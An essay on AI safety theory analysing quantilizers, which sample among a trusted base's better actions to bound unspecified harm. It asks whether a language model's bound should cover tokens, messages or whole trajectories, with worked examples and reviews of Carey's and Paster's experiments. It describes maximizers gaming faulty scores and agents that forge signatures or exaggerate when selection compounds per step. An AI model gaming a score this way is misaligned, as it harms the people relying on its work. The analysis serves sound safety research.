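# What a quantilizer's guarantee covers when a language model writes token by token: tokens, messages or whole trajectories

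## What a quantilizer bounds, and the units a language model offers

A quantilizer is an artificial agent that picks at random among the better options from a trusted source. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected score, but a score seldom covers everything its designers care about. Taylor's example is a system designed to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it crashes the market in the process.

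Quantilizers are of interest mainly because of a theorem that bounds their expected harm even if nobody has specified what the harm would be. But the theorem applies to a single choice, and a language model makes thousands in one answer, so somebody has to decide whether the choice is a token, a message or a whole trajectory. This ambiguity comes from the proof.

### The definition

A quantilizer chooses from a set of possible actions. A base distribution γ gives each action a its probability γ(a) under the trusted source. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. A utility score U(a) ranks the actions, and a number q between 0 and 1 sets how selective the quantilizer is.

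A q-quantilizer ranks the actions from the highest score to the lowest and keeps them in that order until their base probabilities add up to q. It then draws one of the kept actions in proportion to its base probability. The kept probabilities sum to q, so dividing each by q makes them sum to 1, and an action that lies wholly inside the top fraction gets the new probability Q(a) = γ(a)/q. Usually one action straddles the cutoff, and it gets the remaining probability. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that can only take actions the base might have taken.

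A quantilizer needs a rule for actions tied at the cutoff. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) follows Taylor in ordering tied actions arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. The bound below holds under both rules.

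Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.2 chooses among ten actions to cut an office building's electricity bill. The score is the predicted saving, and the base is what a competent building manager would do. The action with the largest predicted saving is to cut power to the whole building overnight, including the fire alarms. The manager would do this one time in a hundred.

| Rank by score | Base probability γ | Quantilizer's probability Q | Ratio Q/γ |
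|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The first three actions have a combined base probability of 0.15. Only 0.05 of the fourth action's base probability falls within the 0.2 cutoff, and dividing that by 0.2 gives the action a probability of 0.25 under the quantilizer.

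### The ratio bound and the bound on harm

No entry in the last column exceeds 5, which is 1/q. This is the ratio bound:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.

For actions above the cut the two sides are equal, and for actions below it the left side is zero. For the action a on the cut, let m be the total base probability of the actions ranked above it. Those actions get m/q of the quantilizer's probability, so a gets the remaining 1 − m/q, or (q − m)/q. The running total reaches q at a, so m + γ(a) is at least q. Therefore q − m is at most γ(a), and a gets at most γ(a)/q.

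Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, with c(a) ≥ 0 throughout. The function c can be anything else it likes, and the designer need not know it. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times the base distribution's expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

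In the electricity example, suppose the blackout has a cost of 1,000 and every other action has a cost of zero. The manager's expected cost is 10 and the quantilizer's is 50, exactly the most the bound allows. A maximizer would choose the blackout every time, at a cost of 1,000. If only the fourth action has a cost, and that cost is 100, the manager's expected cost is 15 and the quantilizer's is 25, well under the permitted 75. If only the eighth has a cost, the quantilizer never incurs it, so the bound holds in all three cases with the same q.

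Taylor uses the same inequality to answer an old worry about agents that aim for "good enough", which is that such an agent might build a maximizer to do the task because that is a very effective way to get a good result. If the base distribution assigns a probability of one in a million to handing the task to a maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer does so with a probability of at most one in ten thousand.

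However, the guarantee is only relative. If a human would cause a disaster one time in a hundred, a 0.01-quantilizer could cause one with probability up to 1 and still satisfy the bound, so the bound rules out nothing.

### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Taylor's second result is that no other strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer when we know only that the cost is non-negative and what its average is under the base distribution.

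In the argument, an opponent sees a rival strategy before choosing where to place the harm. If the rival's probability for some action a exceeds γ(a)/q, the opponent puts all the harm on a and sets its size at 1/γ(a). The base's expected harm is then exactly 1, and the rival's is more than 1/q. So any strategy whose expected harm is never more than 1/q times the base's must obey the ratio bound at every action. Among the strategies that obey it, the quantilizer has the highest expected score, because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the bound allows and gives the rest none. The result does not supply a value for q, so the designer still has to decide how much possible harm a better score is worth.

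Carey proves that a rival strategy has no upper bound on its harm if it gives any probability to an action the base never takes. He applies this to a common compromise, in which a system picks the one action that maximizes a weighted sum of score and resemblance to human demonstrations. As the number of actions approaches a continuum, the base probability of each action approaches zero, and a strategy that picks only one action loses its guarantee altogether. To be safe in Taylor's sense, a system that prefers human-like actions must also randomize over enough of them.

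### What must be true of the harm

The step from the ratio bound to the bound on harm needs c to be non-negative. Carey works out what happens when it is not. He splits an agent's true performance into the explicit score U and an implicit reward I, meaning everything the designer cares about and left out of the score. The human demonstrations are adequate to degree k if the implicit reward averages at least −k under them. If I can never exceed some ceiling b, the quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected explicit score minus

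k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

With b = 0, the implicit reward is pure harm and the result reduces to Taylor's theorem. For q = 0.2 and k = 10, the possible loss is then 50. Raising the ceiling to b = 5 increases it to 70, because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the base's average. If the base is a human whose accidental good deeds offset the bad ones, a quantilizer may discard the good deeds while it multiplies the bad.

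The guarantee disappears if hidden reward has no ceiling. In the table above, let the third action do hidden harm of 1,000 and the eighth do hidden good of 1,000. The manager takes each of these actions one time in ten, so the hidden effects average zero and the demonstrations look harmless. The quantilizer takes the third action half the time and the eighth never, for an expected loss of 500. Replacing 1,000 with larger numbers makes the loss arbitrarily large. When hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. When it has a floor but no ceiling, Carey shows that either imitation or outright maximization beats a quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1. Taylor knew of the difficulty, which MIRI lists among the paper's open problems as the case where ordinary actions have very high or very low expected utility. Another open problem on the list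 is that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

How restrictive the condition is depends on the task. Treating whatever the score omits as possible damage seems tolerable for a narrow job, but much less so for an agent whose ordinary actions have large effects, both good and bad, far downstream.

### KL divergence, an average where the ratio bound is a maximum

Work on language models more often measures the distance between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, the average log ratio between them. With P for the new distribution and γ for the base, the definition in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reads

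KL(P‖γ) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/γ(x)).

The quantilizer in the table puts three quarters of its probability on actions with a ratio of 5 and one quarter on an action with a ratio of 1.67. In natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.75 × 1.61 + 0.25 × 0.51, or about 1.33. The divergence cannot exceed log(1/q), here 1.61, because no single ratio exceeds 1/q.

The converse fails, because KL divergence is an average and can be small even when one action's ratio is very large. For example, a different agent could order the blackout with probability 0.2 and otherwise copy the manager. Its total probability of a blackout is 0.208, a ratio of 20.8, and every other action has a ratio of 0.8. The KL divergence is only about 0.45, a third of the quantilizer's, yet the expected cost is 208, compared with the quantilizer's 50. Taylor's imagined opponent puts the harm on the action with the largest ratio, which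 here is the blackout.

### How a language model produces its choices

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the earlier ones, draws one and appends it. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these steps:

p(x) = ∏ p(xₜ | earlier tokens).

If a three-token reply has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model produces it with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. *AgentRL* (2025) uses the same multiplication in software for training agents, treating a complete token sequence as one high-level action. A single language model therefore gives a distribution over tokens and one over complete answers, and either could serve as γ.

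An agent adds a second party. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the record of a task as

τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T),

where o₀ is the task prompt, each a is one of the model's outputs, such as a tool call or the final response, and each later o is what the environment sends back. Every item is itself a string of tokens, but the model draws only the tokens of its own outputs. A file's contents or a website's reply come from elsewhere and then become part of the context for the next output.

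An agent that quantilizes whole tasks cannot directly choose the complete record, because the environment determines part of it. It can choose a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history. The policy and the environment together determine how likely each record is. Carey takes this approach, writing that to fit multi-step problems into his framework, the action set "must be understood as the set of agent policies".

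### Four candidates for the unit

So the "action" in Taylor's theorem could be at least four things, and each needs its own base distribution and definition of harm.

| Unit | What the base distribution describes | What carries the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The next fragment a human would write, given the text so far | One fragment in its context |
| Message | The complete reply or tool call a human would make at this point | One reply or call |
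| Trajectory or policy | How a human would carry out the whole task | The whole task |
| Visited state | How much of the time a human's way of working spends in each situation | Time spent in a situation |

Some units are larger than a token but smaller than a whole trajectory. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training methods assign credit for a result, divides an episode into turns, turns into segments and segments into tokens. *Let It Flow* (2025) divides the token stream into chunks that each end in a tool call or the end of the task, because the great majority of tokens have no effect outside the model. The same reason might apply to safety, since harm in the world usually requires a tool call that has an effect there. But these works choose a unit to train a model efficiently, and do not address which unit a bound on harm should use.

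Whether a reply counts as one action or many depends on how we describe it. *SeeUPO* (2026) distinguishes token-level training, which treats every token as a time step, from sequence-level training, which treats the complete response as one action. At the sequence level, a single-turn task reduces to one choice given a prompt. The model and its text are the same in both cases. Taylor's theorem applies directly to the whole reply at the sequence level, while at the token level the reply is a long chain of choices and the theorem applies to each one separately.

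The proof applies to any set with a probability for each member, a ranking and a non-negative cost, so the members can be tokens or policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* defines its quantilizer over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, rather than over actions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses a related method that caps the likelihood ratio between a new policy and a safe reference policy at a threshold β, which plays the same role as 1/q. In its question-answering example, the action is a complete generated response. The cap also makes it possible to use data from the safe policy to check whether the new one stays within a tolerated level of loss. That check requires a loss someone can measure, whereas Taylor's bound also covers harms nobody has thought of.

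Experiments can also select over one unit and act over another. Carey tested quantilizers in three environments, a mix of simulated control tasks and video games, each with a deliberately faulty score. He ranked whole human-played episodes by that score, kept the top fraction and trained a network to imitate them, so selection was over episodes but the network acted step by step. The maximizers exploited the faulty score in all three environments and did badly on the true one. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers, but somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of the three environments. One of those two was the pinball game, the only environment that met the theorem's condition on implicit reward. Carey names two gaps between theorem and practice. The experimenter has only samples from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer. A language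 model narrows the first gap because it assigns a probability to any text, though this is the model's estimate and not the human's actual probability.

The choice of unit matters a great deal, as an extreme case shows. Suppose a model always emits the top-scoring token, and that token has a base probability of 0.5 at every step. Token by token, the model is a 0.5-quantilizer, and no token is more than twice as likely as under the base. After 200 tokens, however, it has produced with certainty a reply that the base would write about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts.

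## The case for bounding the whole trajectory

The 200-token reply was possible because the ratio bound applied to each token but not to the reply as a whole. The obvious remedy is to rank complete trajectories for the task, keep the top fraction q and draw one. Then no trajectory is more than 1/q times as likely as it would be if the trusted human did the task.

### From trajectories to outcomes

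Hardly anyone worries about one exact record, word for word. People worry about outcomes, such as an agent deleting a customer database, and a great many different trajectories contain that outcome. Let E be the set of all of them. Adding up the ratio bound over the members of E gives

Q(E) = Σ Q(τ) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(τ) = γ(E)/q,

where both sums run over the trajectories τ in E. So the bound passes to every event that the record can settle. If a human bookkeeper would pay the same invoice twice in one week out of a thousand, a 0.1-quantilizer over whole weeks of bookkeeping does so in at most one week out of a hundred. It makes no difference whether the mistake takes one message or forty, or whether anyone thought of it beforehand.

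A bound on trajectories also limits what happens in each message and at each token, averaged over all the ways the task might have gone up to that point. For example, "the seventh message contains a password" is an event, so its probability is at most 1/q times its probability under the base distribution.

But a bound on the whole trajectory doesn't limit how the agent behaves after one particular history. Suppose the base reaches some situation in 10% of tasks and a 0.5-quantilizer reaches it in 0.2%. Once there, the quantilizer can be up to 100 times as likely as the base to take a given action, because it reaches the situation 50 times less often and the bound allows another factor of 2. This is harmless as long as the situation stays rare.

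### How the factor grows when selection happens at each step

The probability of a trajectory is a product, with one factor for each thing the model does and one for each thing the environment sends back. The environment's factors are the same whoever is acting, so they cancel when we divide the new agent's probability by the base's:

Q(τ)/γ(τ) = ∏ Q(aₜ | hₜ)/γ(aₜ | hₜ),

where hₜ is everything in the record before the action aₜ. If each ratio is at most 1/q and there are T actions, the product is at most q^(−T). In general we can't do better, because a trajectory in which every action lies wholly inside the top fraction has a ratio of exactly q^(−T).

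Consider a task of 10 messages with 100 tokens each, and a 0.5-quantilizer.

| What the quantilizer selects | Selections in the task | Largest factor for the whole task | q needed per selection for a total factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trajectory | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Each message | 10 | 2^10 = 1,024 | 0.933 |
| Each token | 1,000 | 2^1000, about 10^301 | 0.9993 |

A factor of 10^301 gives no protection. Even the factor of 1,024 is weak. If the human does something in more than one task out of 1,024, multiplying that probability by 1,024 gives more than 1, so the model could do it every time without breaking the bound.

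The last column shows how gently the quantilizer would have to select to keep the total at 2. At q = 0.9993, the quantilizer discards only the lowest-scoring 0.07% of the probability at each token. For a longer task of 200 messages with 500 tokens each, q would have to be about 0.999993, which is very nearly plain imitation at every token.

Suppose an agent negotiates a price over ten messages. At any point, half the messages a human negotiator might send contain a small exaggeration, independently of the earlier ones, and exaggerations score higher. A per-message 0.5-quantilizer draws from the exaggerating half each time, so all ten of its messages exaggerate. The human exaggerates in all ten messages in one negotiation out of 1,024, and a 0.5-quantilizer over whole negotiations does so in at most one out of 512. Someone who checked the per-message agent's messages one at a time would find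 nothing unusual for a human.

The same point comes up on the forum LessWrong, in the replies to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* The questioner wonders why a system should sample at all when it could just take the action at the 99th percentile. One respondent thinks this is fine for stacking blocks, provided that the disasters lie among the very highest scores, but adds that a hundred 99th-percentile actions in a row do not make a 99th-percentile policy. If the steps are independent, the base stays in its own top 1% a hundred times in a row with probability 10^(−200), whereas it lands in the top 1% of policies with probability 10^(−2). The respondent doesn't reject chaining altogether. Curing cancer would require behaviour that humans don't normally produce, and a chain of moderate actions might have benefits nobody understands yet, but it would not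 have the quantilizer's guarantee. (This loss of usefulness over long tasks is the main reason to consider smaller units.)

Always taking the single policy at the 99th percentile has no useful guarantee either, so the respondent's contrast needs correcting. The guarantee comes from drawing at random among the top 1% of policies. The questioner's other suggestion, to sample between the 90th and the 99th percentile, does keep a bound. It retains 9% of the base's probability, so no policy becomes more than about 11.1 times as likely as it was under the base, compared with 10 times when sampling from the whole top tenth. Another respondent notes that cutting off the top can be the best choice if the score becomes unreliable fast enough towards the extreme.

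### Choosing a policy

Since the environment supplies part of every trajectory, the agent has to choose a policy instead. Let γ(π) be the base probability of the policy π, and rank policies by their expected score over everything the environment might do. The quantilizer draws one policy from the top fraction q and follows it to the end of the task. For any event E,

Q(E) = Σ Q(π)P(E | π) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(π)P(E | π) = γ(E)/q.

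Here P(E | π) is the probability of E when π runs in the real environment, and it is the same on both sides of the bound. So no event becomes more than 1/q times as likely, even if the designer misjudged the environment and ranked the policies badly, though the selection then loses its benefit.

A language model already provides a distribution over policies. The model uses random numbers to draw its tokens. If we fix those numbers in advance for every history that could arise, the model becomes a deterministic policy, which always gives the same reply to the same history. Each new set of numbers gives a new policy, and drawing one at random and running it once is equivalent to running the model normally. So a designer could draw 1,000 sets of numbers, estimate how well each resulting policy would do on the task, and run one chosen at random from the best 100. This is approximately a 0.1-quantilizer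 over policies.

The base here is the model together with its prompt. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum essay, proposes training a model on human text and prompting it with the statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish the task, in order to get a trustworthy base. But a prompt is itself a strong selection. In a forum note, Carey observes that models such as GPT-3 can count as quantilizers of human text, but with q equal to the likelihood that a human would write the prompt, so the guarantees are very weak. If that likelihood is one in a billion, choosing the top tenth of the replies permits a factor of 10^10 relative to human writing in general. The useful bound is the factor of 10 relative to the prompted model, and the designer can rely on it only if they trust that model.

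The designer also has to decide where a trajectory ends. Suppose an agent with a lasting memory does one task every working day, and a 0.5-quantilizer picks its policy each morning. Any event within one day is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution. But the daily factors multiply, as they did for messages, so for an event that depends on all 250 working days of the year, the factor can reach 2^250, or about 10^75. Treating the whole year as one trajectory would restore the factor of 2, but the designer could then select only once a year.

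### Carey's experiments with filtered trajectories

Ranking policies by expected score takes a lot of computation. Filtering human-played episodes by score and imitating the best takes less, but it selects trajectories rather than policies. Carey used this method in his 2019 experiments, in three environments whose faulty scores rewarded different things.

| Environment | Score the agent received | True measure | Human-played episodes | Quantilizers against plain imitation |
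|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | How far right the car is at each step | How quickly it finishes | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise little different |
| Video Pinball, an Atari game | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Somewhat worse |

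Each maximizer exploited its score differently. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Carey claims in his abstract that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks, but against plain imitation this was clearly true only in Hopper. The one substantial gain came at q = 0.01, which is included in his graph of the results but is below the range of 0.125 to 0.5 given in his text. At that setting the network learned from about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper episodes.

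Carey had expected a gain in Hopper because leaning forward was correlated with good performance among the human players, so the filter selected better episodes. In pinball, lowering q produced no clear trend even in the score that the filter used. Perhaps the trained network did not reflect the selection, which would not be surprising, since the top 1% of 380 episodes is only about four episodes.

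The way the Hopper agent chose its movements also weakens the experiment's connection to the theorem. The networks predicted how likely a human was to push each joint backward, leave it alone or push it forward. The agent then made the average of these movements instead of drawing one at random. If humans push a joint forward half the time and backward half the time, the average is to leave it alone, which they may never do, and the ratio bound gives no protection against actions the base never takes. The experiments are best read as early evidence that selecting good demonstrations can reduce the gaming of a faulty score. Carey did not measure whether any particular outcome stayed within 1/q times its base rate.

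### What an imitator of successes does next

Suppose that training works perfectly and the network reproduces the filtered records exactly. Let the score be simply success or failure, written S for success, and let the filter keep every success. Then q is P(S), the fraction of the base's attempts that succeed. After a history h, the action a appears in the kept records with frequency

P(a | h, S) = P(a | h) · P(S | h, a) / P(S | h).

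This is Bayes' rule. The base takes a after h and then succeeds with probability P(a | h) · P(S | h, a). Dividing by P(S | h), the overall chance of success from h, gives the share of successful continuations that begin with a. If a doubles the chance of success, it is twice as frequent among successful continuations as among all the base's continuations from h.

If the environment is deterministic, the bound still holds. The probability of success just after one action is then the same as just before the next, so when we multiply the ratios along a successful trajectory, everything cancels except the 1/P(S) at the start. The product is 1/q, which matches the bound.

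This fails when success depends partly on luck. For example, suppose a task begins with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent succeeds whatever it does. If it lands tails, only one action leads to success, and the base takes that action 1% of the time. The base succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, so 1/q is about 2. But every successful record that begins with tails contains the rare action, so a policy that imitates the successes always takes it after tails, 100 times as often as the base does.

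| | Tails followed by the rare action | Ratio to the base | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.005 | 1 | 0.505 |
| The successful records | 0.0099 | 1.98 | 1 |
| A policy that imitates those records | 0.5 | 100 | 1 |
| A 0.505-quantilizer over policies | 0.0099 | 1.98 | 0.51 |

The successful records obey the bound because only about 1% of them contain tails, though all of those include the rare action. When the imitator acts, however, the fair coin comes up tails half the time, so the imitator takes the rare action about half the time. The quantilizer over policies can't benefit from lucky tosses in this way. It ranks policies by their average performance over heads and tails, and has a probability of 0.01/0.505, or about 2%, of drawing the policy that takes the rare action.

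Suppose the rare action is a harmful one, such as forgery. A clerk needs a manager's signature by the end of the day, and the manager is in the office half the time. When she is away, a human clerk would forge the signature one time in a hundred. An agent trained only on the days when the paperwork went through forges it every time she is away.

We can calculate how much luck weakens the bound. Each time the environment responds, the ratio is multiplied by the chance of success before the response divided by the chance after it. In the coin example, tails lowers the chance from 0.505 to 0.01, a factor of 50.5. Multiplying by the 1.98 that the bound allows gives 100. These factors compound over a long task. If a task requires success on three such coin tosses, 1/q is about 7.8, yet the imitator takes the rare action three times in one task out of eight, a million times the base rate. Filtering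 whole trajectories can therefore lead to the same multiplication over steps that it was supposed to avoid.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, study this fault as a cause of low scores. They look at methods such as Decision Transformer, which train a model to predict the next action from the current state and the total reward over the rest of the record. The user then asks for a high reward to get good behaviour. In their gambling example, a safe action always yields 1, a gamble yields 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the training data contain both equally often. Among the records with a reward of 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble. An agent that imitates these records averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or about −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

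They also prove that, given unlimited data, the imitator reliably reaches a goal if knowing that a record reached it gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. The ratio bound needs the same condition, because under it the imitator's own trajectories have the same distribution as the kept records. The coin example violates the condition, since knowing that a record succeeded makes heads almost certain. The theorem also states the converse, that an imitator reliably reaches its goal only if the condition holds. The coin example appears to be an exception, because its imitator succeeds every time. So an agent can have a perfect success rate while far exceeding the bound.

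Paster and colleagues propose a method called ESPER, which sorts the records into groups such that knowing a record's group doesn't help predict the environment's responses. It labels every record with the average reward of its group and trains the imitator on these averages. A gamble that happened to win is therefore labelled −2.5, the average for gambling. In the gambling task ESPER scored 1.0, the maximum, against −0.02 for ordinary conditioning on reward. It also did better at Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent (0.99 against 0.8) and at the puzzle game 2048 (0.81 against 0.57). The groups amount to data sets from different policies, so ESPER in effect chooses among policies instead of filtering trajectories. The experiments measured reward, though, and don't show whether the learned groups exclude luck well enough to support a bound on harm.

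Paster and colleagues add that the problem does not show up in most benchmarks, such as simulated locomotion and Atari games, because they are deterministic or nearly so. Hopper is a simulated locomotion task and Video Pinball is an Atari game, so Carey's results on them probably show little about how luck affects a filtered quantilizer. A language model's work is closer to conversation, which Paster and colleagues list among the tasks where chance matters.

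A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that a quantilizer is trivial to make if the training data include rewards, because the model can be conditioned on a reward in the top 5%. As the coin example shows, this works only where luck has little effect on who gets into the top 5%. The commenter also describes feeding the model's outputs back into its training data, so that the top 5% gradually rises. Even without luck, the guarantee then weakens with each round. If each round's outputs replaced the old data entirely, three rounds would permit a factor of 20^3, or 8,000, relative to the original humans.

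### Tasks that cannot be run many times

To draw from the top 1% of complete attempts by sampling, a designer needs about 100 attempts for each one used. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes this one of its main objections, since the gain over the base model is small for so much computation. Selecting at each message takes far less. Picking the better of two drafts at each of ten messages takes 20 messages in all, while picking the best of 1,024 complete attempts takes 10,240. But the selection compounds across messages, which both saves the computation and loses the guarantee. Ten choices between two drafts can lead to a trajectory that the base model would produce about once in a thousand attempts.

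A more serious difficulty is that many tasks happen only once. An agent that has emailed a customer can't unsend the email and try another version, and the attempts that the designer discards still do harm. If the designer runs 100 real attempts to find the best one, their combined expected harm is 100 times that of a single attempt by the base, even before the designer uses the result. That is the most the theorem allows a 0.01-quantilizer.

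This objection doesn't apply where attempts leave no trace. A model that only answers a question can write 100 complete answers and show the user one. An agent that repairs software can work on 100 copies of the code and put one into use. For other tasks, the designer needs a simulation. Carey notes that Nikhil Mishra and colleagues independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 as a planning method that ranks policies by their expected performance in a learned world model. *The Tail and the Judge* (2026), a thesis on reinforcement learning, describes planning agents that simulate many action sequences and carry out the one that their learned world model scores highest. It warns that such selection can fail because the candidates may include nothing good, or because the scores may be wrong exactly where accuracy matters.

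The effect of a wrong judge on the bound depends on what the agent selects in the simulation. If it selects a policy, the ratio bound holds however poor the simulation is, because the bound doesn't depend on the ranking. Selecting a fixed sequence of actions is riskier. The simulated customer may accept an offer that the real one refuses, and an agent that continues with its script then does something no human would do after a refusal. The agent could make a new plan whenever reality departs from the simulation, but that is per-step selection again. If it picks from the best fifth of the available plans each time, replanning ten times loosens the bound by a factor of 5^10, or nearly ten million.

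## The case for bounding each step

Bounding the whole trajectory makes an agent less useful than bounding each step, and the gap grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, and at each one a human picks the better of two options half the time. The score is the number of good picks, so the human averages 50. A 0.1-quantilizer over trajectories averages about 59, and a 0.01-quantilizer about 63. A 0.5-quantilizer that selects at every step picks the better option every time and scores 100.

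The trajectory quantilizers gain so little because good and bad picks largely cancel over 100 steps, so most human trajectories have similar totals. The standard deviation of the totals is 5. The top tenth of a bell curve averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, for a gain of 8.8, and the top hundredth averages about 2.67, for a gain of 13.3. With T steps the standard deviation is √T/2, so for the same q, making the task 100 times as long makes the total gain only 10 times as large, which is a tenth as much per step.

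| Steps in the task | Good picks, 0.1-quantilizer over trajectories | Good picks, 0.01-quantilizer over trajectories | Good picks, 0.5-quantilizer at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.8% | 63.3% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 50.9% | 51.3% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.09% | 50.13% | 100% |

A designer could lower q to make up for this, but the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful. Keeping only the trajectories with at least 75 good picks out of 100 requires a q of about one in 3.5 million. At that setting, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution could happen every time without violating the bound.

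The example assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that one worker in ten makes good picks 90% of the time and the other nine do so 50% of the time. The base then averages 54 good picks. The top tenth of trajectories comes almost entirely from the skilled worker, so a 0.1-quantilizer over trajectories averages about 90, and this 90% rate holds however long the task is. Whole-trajectory selection works well when some trajectories are better from beginning to end. A language model trained on many people's writing probably has a lot of this variation, since some writers are much better than others. Less of it remains once the prompt and the opening messages have settled what sort of writer the model is imitating, and the results are then closer to those in the table.

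### Selection measured in bits

Keeping the top half of the options takes one bit of information. A q-quantilizer has about log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. When ratios multiply from step to step, bits add, so a 0.5-quantilizer applied at each of 100 steps has 100 bits of selection, compared with 3.3 for a 0.1-quantilizer applied to whole trajectories.

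This gives a more general version of the square-root argument. Suppose a task has T steps that are independent under the base distribution, each scored between 0 and 1. Any strategy that obeys the ratio bound over trajectories can then beat the base's average total by at most

√(T ln(1/q)/2).

For 100 steps and q = 0.1, the limit is 10.7, and the quantilizer reaches 8.8. By the same formula, raising the share of good picks from one half to three quarters takes at least 18 bits for 100 steps and at least 180 for 1,000. Keeping the work at each step equally good requires the number of bits to grow in proportion to the length of the task, which is a reason to give each step its own allowance.

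But bits measure how far selection has moved from the base distribution, and are a poor measure of how much harm it can do. One bit is enough to decide whether to delete a database, and one bit per step for 100 steps is enough to single out one trajectory from 2^100, or about 10^30.

Per-step selection also doesn't give a better score under the same overall bound. If the designer allows a total factor of 10 for the 100-step task and divides it evenly, each step gets a factor of 10^(1/100), or about 1.023, and the score hardly changes.

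| Largest factor for the whole task | Average good picks, selecting over trajectories | Average good picks, dividing the factor evenly among the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.0 | 50.3 |
| 10 | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| 100 | 63.3 | 52.4 |

Concentrating the factor of 10 on four of the steps gives 51.6, which is only slightly better. We should expect this from Taylor's optimality result, since no strategy under the same ratio bound can score higher than the quantilizer over trajectories. Per-step selection reaches its largest factor only when every pick in a trajectory is good, which almost never happens with such gentle selection, so most of the permitted factor goes unused. The per-step quantilizer that scores 100 does so because its designer has given up the bound on the whole trajectory, which leaves the question of whether the remaining bound is enough.

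The information view also suggests an objection to all quantilizers. A q-quantilizer scores about as well as a perfect optimizer that has to specify its whole plan in log₂(1/q) bits. For example, a 10-bit number can pick out any plan on a numbered list of 1,024 drawn from the base distribution, and the best of them will typically lie somewhere near the top thousandth of the base. So if limiting an optimizer's output to a few bits doesn't make it safe, perhaps quantilizing doesn't either.

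However, the equivalence covers only the score. With a fixed list, the optimizer picks the same plan every time, so it lacks the quantilizer's bound on harm. The equivalence also holds only up to a constant number of bits. Ten extra bits may matter little when comparing scores, but they raise the permitted harm a thousandfold.

### Taylor's repeated games

The 100-step task is a repeated game, and according to MIRI, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Taylor also analysed the case where the games are independent and both the score and the harm add up across them.

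Her simplest case has two games. In each one the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score, and the base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 that selects over pairs of numbers draws uniformly from the pairs that sum to at least 1.5. If it selects in each game separately, both numbers lie between 0.875 and 1. The average total is about 1.67 when it selects over pairs and 1.875 when it selects separately, compared with 1 for the base distribution.

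The difference in score is small with two games but grows as the number of games increases. With 100 games, selecting over the whole series averages about 55 points out of 100, while selecting in each game averages almost 94.

Suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. The base produces such a pair one time in 64. Selection over pairs produces one an eighth of the time, the eightfold increase that the bound permits. Selection in each game produces one every time, a 64-fold increase, so the guarantee does not hold for separate selection when the harm depends on the combination.

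If each number instead carries its own harm, whatever the other number is, then the expected harm in each game is at most eight times the base's. The sum is therefore also at most eight times the base's. For T independent games with additive cost,

Σ E_Q[c(aₜ)] ≤ (1/q) Σ E_γ[c(aₜ)].

The factor stays at 1/q for any number of games. This is the best argument for selecting at each step, since the designer gets the full benefit of selection in every game, but the factor enters the guarantee only once.

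In the 100-step task, suppose every good pick also does one unit of hidden harm. The human does 50 units on average, and the per-step 0.5-quantilizer does 100, exactly twice as much. The 0.1-quantilizer over trajectories does about 59, though its bound would allow 500. If the designer knows that harm adds up this way, selecting over trajectories gives up about 41 good picks, mainly to guard against dangerous combinations of picks, which this task doesn't have.

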